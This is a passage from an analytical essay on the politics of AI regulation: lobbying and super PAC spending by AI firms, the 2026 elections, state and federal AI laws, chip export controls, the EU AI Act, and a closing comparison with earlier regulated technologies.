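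Lobbying filings cover every subject a company lobbies on, which for Meta include privacy and children's safety online. They also reveal little about what the company wants. Listing a bill in a filing does not show whether the company supported it, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes.

Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a little over $2.1 million on lobbying in the third quarter, and both lobbied on chip exports, which Anthropic wants to restrict and Nvidia wants to expand. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

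Companies also lobby more when the government threatens them. Anthropic's spending rose during a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which had to take models offline while it negotiated. More lobbying may therefore be a sign that the government is getting tougher.

Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that the industry was lobbying as much for supportive industrial policy as against regulation. Stigler would have expected companies to seek the government's help as well as freedom from its rules.

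European figures cover the broader digital industry. In October 2025 the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the EU's transparency register to estimate that digital companies and their associations spent €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent the most, about €10 million. Companies declare these amounts themselves, and much of the lobbying concerns subjects other than AI.

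### Two super PAC networks

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The two largest AI super PAC networks in the 2026 elections, Leading the Future and Public First, wanted different laws.

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave it $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to HR NEWS (2026). One of Leading the Future's affiliates supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI pays for advertisements about policy.

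The network wants light national rules in place of separate state laws. Its supporters reasonably argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. Its critics think the real aim is to stop states from enforcing their laws while Congress does little. A strict national law could also replace the state laws, so the expense of following fifty sets of rules is not in itself a reason for light ones.

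Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Public First wants frontier developers to disclose more about their models, supports chip export controls and opposes the preemption of state laws. It has separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans, and a bipartisan one. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026, and Amodei gave $1 million himself.

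Both groups of donors may believe in their cause. Leading the Future's donors could also profit from fewer rules, and Anthropic could profit from rules that burden its competitors more than itself.

Reports disagree about how much of Public First's money came from Anthropic. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News (2026) says half of this came from Anthropic, but Anthropic's $20 million gift is only about a quarter of the total.

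Anthropic made its gift on the condition that the group not spend it on elections, according to HR NEWS's summary of an investigation by the Intercept. Such a condition changes a group's plans only if the gift is larger than what the group would have spent on other work anyway. Suppose a group has $80 million, including a $20 million gift that it can spend only on research and education. If it already planned to spend $20 million on that work, it can use the gift there and still spend the other $60 million on elections.

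Voters cannot easily see who funds either network, because both have nonprofit arms that do not have to name their donors. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election finance laws, alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that Leading the Future's two candidate affiliates paid suppliers through shell companies to hide how they spent their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

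Estimates of AI spending on the elections range from $44 million to $265 million, mostly because they cover different things.

| What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Both networks' spending on 40 candidates by the end of June | at least $44 million |
| Both networks' direct spending on elections by late October | about $59 million |
| Both networks' total spending, partly from their own figures | at least $117 million |
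| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups | over $180 million |
| Commitments through all AI super PACs | at least $265 million |

The June figure is from CNBC (2026). The Intercept's analysis of federal records gives $50.7 million for the primaries and $8.5 million for the general election up to late October. NDTV Profit later reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. Spending in the campaign's last days could explain only part of the gap, and the higher total probably also includes advertisements that federal records do not count as supporting or opposing a candidate.

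The $180 million estimate comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) and counts money the groups received, whether or not they spent it. The largest estimate, from Quartz (2026), includes pledged money and other committees. Meta alone planned to spend $65 million through its own super PACs, according to Sludge (2026).

Other donors spent more. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, although he has many political interests besides AI. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, spent $166 million. Across all industries, corporations spent about $737 million, according to Orlando Advocate's *Corporate Political Spending Hits $737 Million in 2026 Midterms* (2026).

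### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's founders borrowed Fairshake's strategy of building a large fund, supporting friendly candidates in both parties, and attacking a few opponents so that other politicians will avoid becoming targets. Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written the RAISE Act, one of the first AI safety laws to pass a state legislature. In 2026 Bores ran in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up.

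Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million against one primary candidate, and Public First's network spent $13.2 million supporting him, according to totals based on federal records. NDTV Profit put the supporting figure at $15 million. Using the lower figure, the race accounted for about two-fifths of the two networks' spending on the year's primaries.

Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher, a colleague in the state legislature, had 39.1%. Nadler, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and New York's governor supported Lasher, and a super PAC that Bloomberg funded spent $10 million on Lasher's behalf. Money from AI interests favored Bores, but total spending by these outside groups slightly favored Lasher.

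Nobody can tell whether Leading the Future changed the result. Bores finished four points behind, so a modest effect could have been enough. But Lasher was a strong candidate, and many observers thought the attacks helped Bores by letting him run as an opponent of the AI industry. Bores said the spending drew more attention to AI.

Leading the Future lost some of its support because of the victory. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he would not give again. He started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats.

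Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, which included the primary. Its organizers attributed the money to anger at attacks on candidates who favored AI regulation. Fundraisers have an obvious reason to say this, but the timing is consistent with it. If they are right, Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat one candidate, lost a gift three times as large and helped its opponents raise $20 million.

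Both networks then mostly withdrew. The Intercept found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. It linked the retreat to public hostility toward data centers and AI. A simpler explanation for part of the retreat may be that many congressional seats are safe for one party, so their primaries decide who will hold them.

### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 won seats, according to an NDTV Profit count published while two of the races were still undecided. Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats, and many had little record on AI.

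Candidates who won with Public First's backing include Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the country's broadest state AI laws. Earlier in the year, the group spent more than $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, in a primary she narrowly won. It also backed a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has proposed a law on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

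The Leading the Future network's most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where Darline Graham, a Republican, lost a Senate seat in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. NDTV Profit reported that the network spent more than $4.1 million supporting her. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the figure at $4.8 million and says the money came through a new super PAC with close links to the network. Democrats did well nationally, so her defeat is weak evidence that AI money hurt her.

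Leading the Future had a higher win rate than Public First, 85% against 59%, but win rates don't measure how much a group's spending affected the results. If a group backs 48 candidates who each have an 85% chance of winning without its help, an average of 41 will win even if its money has no effect. A group that backs candidates in close races will have a lower win rate, even if it changes several results. To measure the effect, researchers would have to estimate each candidate's chance of winning without the money and allow for the national swing to the Democrats.

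Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates the group helped most, called for federal guardrails on AI.

### Deterrence, access and the wording of laws

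A super PAC may influence legislators it never spends money on. Suppose it can afford to attack five legislators and lowers each one's chance of re-election by ten percentage points. If only ten legislators sponsor strict AI bills, each faces a 50% risk of attack, so sponsoring a bill lowers her chance of re-election by five points on average. If 100 do, the average drop is half a point. The threat therefore works best when few legislators are willing to ignore it, and each new sponsor slightly reduces the risk for the next.

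Researchers could test for this deterrent effect by checking whether, after Bores lost, legislators who still had a primary ahead became less willing to sponsor AI bills than those who did not. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who works for a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money, and the November exit poll gives them some reason to. But a super PAC can attack a candidate over taxes or crime without mentioning AI, so an unpopular industry can still hurt a candidate's chances.

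Gaining access is a good reason to support a candidate who was going to win anyway. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, even ordinary donors got meetings with senior officials more easily, and a new representative is likely to take a call from a group that spent $600,000 on her campaign. According to Issue One, the six companies in the lobbying table had 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, about three for every five members of Congress. If more legislators published their official calendars and visitor logs, the public could see whom these lobbyists meet.

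Access is most valuable to a group that only needs to block a bill. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", which means 41 senators can stop it.

But the same rule, which favors existing law, can also block Leading the Future's own bill to have Congress override state laws. That bill would normally need 60 votes too, and state laws remain in force until Congress acts. Public First therefore needs only 41 senators to protect state laws, although it needs 60 to pass national safety rules.

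The most direct evidence of influence would be a change in a bill's wording. Researchers can compare successive drafts with the amendments a company asked for. Even a close match would not prove the company caused the change, because legislators might have wanted the same wording for their own reasons. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar warning by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter about agency rules.

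### Shaping what officials know

Companies can influence policy before anyone drafts a bill. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry gains influence. Agenda-setting, or steering attention toward some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Thirteen experts mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information.

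The experts worried mainly that the industry would prevent regulation, weaken it or make it favor some goals over others. Their answers are informed opinions, useful for identifying kinds of influence but not for measuring how strong each one is. A company that persuades officials to study distant dangers instead of current ones, or the reverse, may never have to oppose a bill, and little of this work would appear in lobbying totals.

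When a US agency proposes a rule, it must usually invite public comments and consider them. Some scholars fear that companies will control information by sending so much technical material that officials come to depend on it. To test this, Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 possible AI rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They left out very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, then used language models to help find and classify the sources people cited.

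Businesses cited less evidence than most other organizations. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were not clearly more likely than others to cite their own work, and 38 commenters, including universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

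This is evidence against the idea that AI companies overwhelm regulators with research in public comments. It is weaker evidence about their overall influence, because a developer can also give an agency inside information without citing anything, explain its case in a private meeting or leave the legal arguments to a trade association. In the study, trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses.

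Earlier findings differ on how much comments matter. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Yackee and others that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed and rejected comments from well-funded groups, because a record of considering objections helps a rule survive a lawsuit.

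## AI laws that passed, were weakened or failed

Lobbying and campaign money matter only if they change what governments do. By December 2026, several American states and the European Union had passed broad AI laws, but Congress had not. These laws, and the bills that failed, test the argument's fifth premise, that elected governments enact only what voters or organized interests press for. Counting the laws that passed would be a poor test, because a bill can pass after losing the provision its supporters cared about most.

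### From liability to disclosure in California

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write plans for preventing catastrophes, send them to the state attorney general and keep the ability to shut their models down. The attorney general could have held developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The State Assembly passed the bill by a wide margin, but the California Chamber of Commerce and other organizations urged a veto, Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports. The chamber later thanked Newsom in a statement that said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

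In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mostly criticized the bill's design. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also mentioned that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. It is hard to tell from the message whether the bill's design or a wish not to upset a valuable industry mattered more to him.

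Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, although it also singles out large developers. His objection to that focus therefore cannot explain why he rejected SB 1047 but accepted SB 53. The bigger difference is how much each bill demanded. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). It has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

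Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California lawmakers made significant changes to SB 53, the lighter law, at developers' request. But experts from outside the industry, whom Newsom had convened after the veto, also recommended rules based on transparency.

### New York's lost ban and Illinois's new audits

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The original version would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). This ban would have applied whatever the company disclosed. AI companies urged Governor Kathy Hochul to make the bill more like SB 53, and she opened negotiations with a proposal that copied the California law almost word for word. Legislators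 won back a few stronger provisions, but not the release ban.

| | Limit on releasing a model | Outside audit | Maximum fine (first violation, later ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, original bill | Not if the risk was unreasonable | Every year | $10 million, $30 million |
| New York, amended law | None | None | $1 million, $3 million |
| California SB 53 | None | None | $1 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, $3 million |

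The main duties in all three states apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a developer just above that threshold, New York's maximum fine for a first violation fell from 2% to 0.2% of revenue. The fines for New York and California come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Events in New York are good evidence of industry influence, because companies asked for a particular legislative model and Governor Hochul then proposed it. She may also have wanted two large states to have the same rules. She may not be responsible for removing the audits. Cooley treats them as part of the act she renegotiated, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says legislators had already removed them in an earlier amendment.

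New York went further than California by requiring large developers to file disclosure statements every two years and pay for a state office to oversee them. It also lets its financial regulator add reporting requirements without a new law, so officials can demand more information as AI changes, but they still cannot stop a release.

Illinois then made the shared template stricter. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds a yearly independent audit and stronger whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also stops local governments from regulating AI. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

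The industry disagreed about the bill. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards existed. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the state House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate. State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. A safety plan published for one state can be read in the other 49, so these disclosure laws have some effect everywhere.

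TechNet's complaint is reasonable, but the audit is narrower than the complaint suggests. Scott Wisor, who helped shape the bill for the advocacy group Secure AI, told Dougherty that the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework. A company could follow a weak framework and still release a dangerous model. It could also relax the framework, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause.

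### Colorado, Connecticut and Utah

Colorado's 2024 AI Act addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It required companies that built or used "high-risk" AI, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, to take steps to prevent it from discriminating. Many in the technology industry said the cost would lead companies to avoid doing business in the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued. In April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while the case continued, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

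Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's AI act on 14 May, before the original had taken effect or any court had ruled on its legality. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains that the new law covers software that processes personal data to produce outputs such as scores, rankings or recommendations, but only when someone uses it for an important decision. The law mainly requires companies to notify people, and it drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

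The replacement also gives insurers, lenders and health organizations special treatment. But it is tougher in one respect, because it voids contract terms that would make others pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology, according to Holland & Knight (2026). For example, an employer could not use such a term to pass the cost of its discrimination to the software's developer.

Colorado retreated from its AI law after years of negotiation, warnings that companies would leave, and two lawsuits. Any one of these might have been enough, so the case does not show how much lobbying alone achieved.

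Connecticut's SB 5 is the clearest state example of an industry defeat. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA, a technology trade group, opposed the bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May, saying the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Governor Ned Lamont signed it anyway. Trade groups can make the same objection to almost any state AI law.

In Utah, the strongest known opposition came from the White House. HB 286, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. They would also have had to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that children could foreseeably access. The bill cleared a House committee with no votes against it. In February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically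 opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in a Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Other issues may have decided the primary, but writing an AI safety bill did not stop him from winning. He plans to propose the bill again.

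### Overriding the states

A company that loses a fight over a state law can ask the federal government to override it. This override, called preemption, would relieve companies of conflicting duties. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, points to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so.

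The case for preemption may have been stronger than the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 suggests. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, later called it a "messaging amendment" meant to start a conversation and said he was "flabbergasted" that it passed the House, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*. That November, Trump and House leaders tried to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

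Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI rules the department considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement saying that federal regulation displaces conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

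An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state law. To strike down a state law, a court would have to find that the law conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute. The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can still influence a state without a ruling, and Colorado rewrote its act while the Justice Department was suing the state.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but let them regulate how people use AI. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and pay for audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These duties were stricter than those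 in any of the three state laws on frontier models.

Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, criticized its preemption of state laws, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Brad Carson, the former congressman who co-founded Public First, said it would turn the states' minimum protections into a maximum. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an advocacy group he leads ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to change course. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze.

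The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. If a model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", the Commerce Secretary could order its developer to suspend work on it, including internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would also have barred states from adding requirements for risk transparency, audits or incident reports.

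On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline that replaced this clause with floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws stand. For example, if federal law required an audit every two years, a state could still require one every year, which the July bill would have prevented. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might continue without him.

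Floor preemption protects the states' role but gives companies little of the uniformity they wanted. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are stricter, which is not obvious if a state requires more frequent audits and the federal law requires more thorough ones. Developers may therefore have less reason to accept the federal duties, and the bill may need their acceptance to win Republican votes.

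### What the new Congress can pass

A federal bill must normally get through committees in both the House and the Senate, pass both chambers and win the president's signature, and it can be stopped at any of these steps. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that in July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to start debating the defense bill, short of 60, so the bill did not move forward.

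Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. The table shows how many Republican votes they would need if every member voted and every Democrat agreed.

| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | up to 31 |
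| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

The Democrats can pass an AI safety bill in the House, block a preemption bill, hold hearings and demand documents from companies without Republican help. To make the safety bill law, they need four Republican senators and either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Getting four Republican senators is realistic on some subjects. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to move ahead with a bill on energy permits that would also protect electricity customers from some data center costs.

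Supporters of the 2025 moratorium had put it in a type of tax and spending bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most safety rules for AI models would not qualify for such a bill, because Senate rules require each provision to affect the budget directly.

Committees can delay a bill that few people oppose. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some Democrats wanted a special committee on AI to avoid this problem, but other politicians, rather than the industry, opposed it. Lau and colleagues report that several incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own authority.

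Schruers, Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, disagreed about preemption at a December panel in Washington, but none of them predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Stricter proposals are less likely to pass. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, for instance, want to pause advanced AI development until the government creates an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. Trump, who has refused a much milder slowdown, would need to sign their bill.

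### Nvidia's chips and the defense bill

The chip export case began with an industry victory. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Chinese companies could. Nvidia led lobbying against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from that year's defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that weeks later the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue.

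Congress never voted on the H200 decision. The Commerce Department can allow or block chip exports by itself, so Nvidia needed to persuade only the administration. By May 2026 the department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

Tighter rules already had strong support in Congress. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), a House committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for Banks's next proposal, the AI Overwatch Act. But in July the House passed its version of the defense bill without a comparable measure.

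In late October, the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a former executive of one of Nvidia's customers whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair but said he had never believed she was a spy. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. At a closed hearing on 1 December, Huang accepted that some of the company's chips had reached China illicitly but denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the law.

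By 3 December, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to attach three bills to next year's defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

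The defense bill is useful for enacting other measures because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in it, because he wants more military spending and money for the war in Iran. But lobbyists can get a measure removed while a few negotiators settle the final text in private, as happened with the Gain AI Act.

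The new ban would cover Blackwell chips, which are a generation more advanced than the H200, so it would leave the H200 approval in place. Trump already opposes selling Blackwells to China, so the ban would mostly stop him, or a later president within the ban's term, from changing that policy. An earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act also gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licenses by joint resolution. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would probably need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop a sale he wanted.

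Nvidia also had less to lose than before. It had stopped selling H200s to China and told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the latest quarter. Just before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software. It also signaled that it might support limits on exports to American adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The chip equipment industry also won a concession. Companies such as ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face a complete ban.

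Huang makes a serious case against the controls. He argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, its Chinese competitor, a protected market in which to grow and improve its own chips. If he is right, tighter controls could eventually weaken the American lead. An official who approved the H200 sales may have accepted this argument without being lobbied.

### Europe's duties and delays

The European Union has stronger powers over AI models than any American state. Under its AI Act of 2024, companies that provide general-purpose models must document how they built them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For the most capable models, they must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth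 of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties and proposed self-regulation for general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The final act kept binding rules, which have applied since August 2025.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models only in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It has had these powers for about four months, too short a time to judge whether it will use them against a major developer.

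The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause, so the industry got most of what it wanted. The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This is plausible too, since companies cannot easily comply with a rule before anyone has specified what compliance involves. The same amendment banned AI tools that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, so European lawmakers tightened some rules while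 delaying others.

### Pressure, veto points and honest disagreement

Each of these laws had organized supporters. This fits the fifth premise but is weak evidence for it, because almost every bill has organized supporters. A government that restricted AI when nobody was campaigning for it would be a clear counterexample, but none of these cases is one. The pessimistic conclusion depends more on why governments did less than campaigners for stricter rules wanted, and the reasons differ from case to case.

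Lobbying best explains the loss of New York's release ban and the removal of the Gain AI Act, because in both cases companies asked for a specific change and officials made it. Veto points better explain why Congress has passed no safety rules for frontier models. They have also blocked a measure the industry wanted, the 2025 moratorium, which the House approved and the Senate removed.

Newsom's veto and Europe's delay were partly due to disagreement about the merits of the rules. A government is not failing to govern when it rejects a badly designed rule or waits for the standards a rule depends on.

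Fear of losing to rivals is the hardest cause to isolate. Newsom mentioned California's AI companies, and critics of Colorado's act warned that businesses would stay away. Lobbyists also use this argument, so an official who makes it may have heard it from them or reached it independently.

Of the five state laws now on the books, only Connecticut's passed after a major trade group asked for a veto of the whole bill. Illinois kept its audit requirement over TechNet's objections, but two leading developers supported the bill. Europe adopted its duties for general-purpose models despite opposition from parts of the industry. On a generous count, then, three laws have passed despite industry opposition. Colorado's original act would be a fourth if it had taken effect, and the chip controls may be added to the count if Congress passes the defense bill.

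The American record better supports the claim that AI restrictions are too weak when they pass than the claim that they never pass. None of the three state laws on frontier models lets officials stop the release of a dangerous model. The EU's AI Act gives officials a power of that kind, so at least one democratic system has been able to enact it.

It is less certain that New York needed the ban it dropped on models that posed an "unreasonable" risk. The ban would have done more good than harm only if someone could tell which models those were, and when the legislature passed it, the state had no office to oversee frontier developers. A cautious company might have held back a useful model to avoid a fine, and a careless one might have released a dangerous model and called the risk reasonable.

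## Earlier technologies and how they came to be restricted

Most AI laws are too new to judge, but several older technologies have long records. The table compares seven of them, including some that governments may have restricted too much. A warning counts as serious if it came from a qualified scientist or a public body. The table leaves out local bans and, for nuclear power, the licensing that existed from when the industry began. Another historian might choose different dates, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide to how quickly governments acted.

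| Technology | First serious warning | First binding rule | Who stood to lose | Did voters press for it? | Visible disaster first? | Substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline (US) | 1922 | 1973 | Makers of lead additives, oil refiners | Only as part of a wider demand for clean air | Yes, 49 years earlier | Yes |
| Tobacco (US) | 1950 | 1965 (warning labels) | Cigarette makers, tobacco farmers | Hardly at first | No | No close one |
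| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | 1978 (US aerosols), 1987 (treaty) | A few chemical companies, their customers | Yes, and as shoppers | Not for aerosols; the ozone hole preceded the treaty | For aerosols; mostly unproven for other uses |
| Drug approval after thalidomide (US) | 1960 | 1962 | Drug companies | Yes, once the news broke | Yes | Other sedatives |
| Nuclear power | 1957 | 1978 (Austria's ban) | Reactor builders, utilities | Yes, in referendums | Not in Austria; yes in Italy | Yes, mostly fossil fuels |
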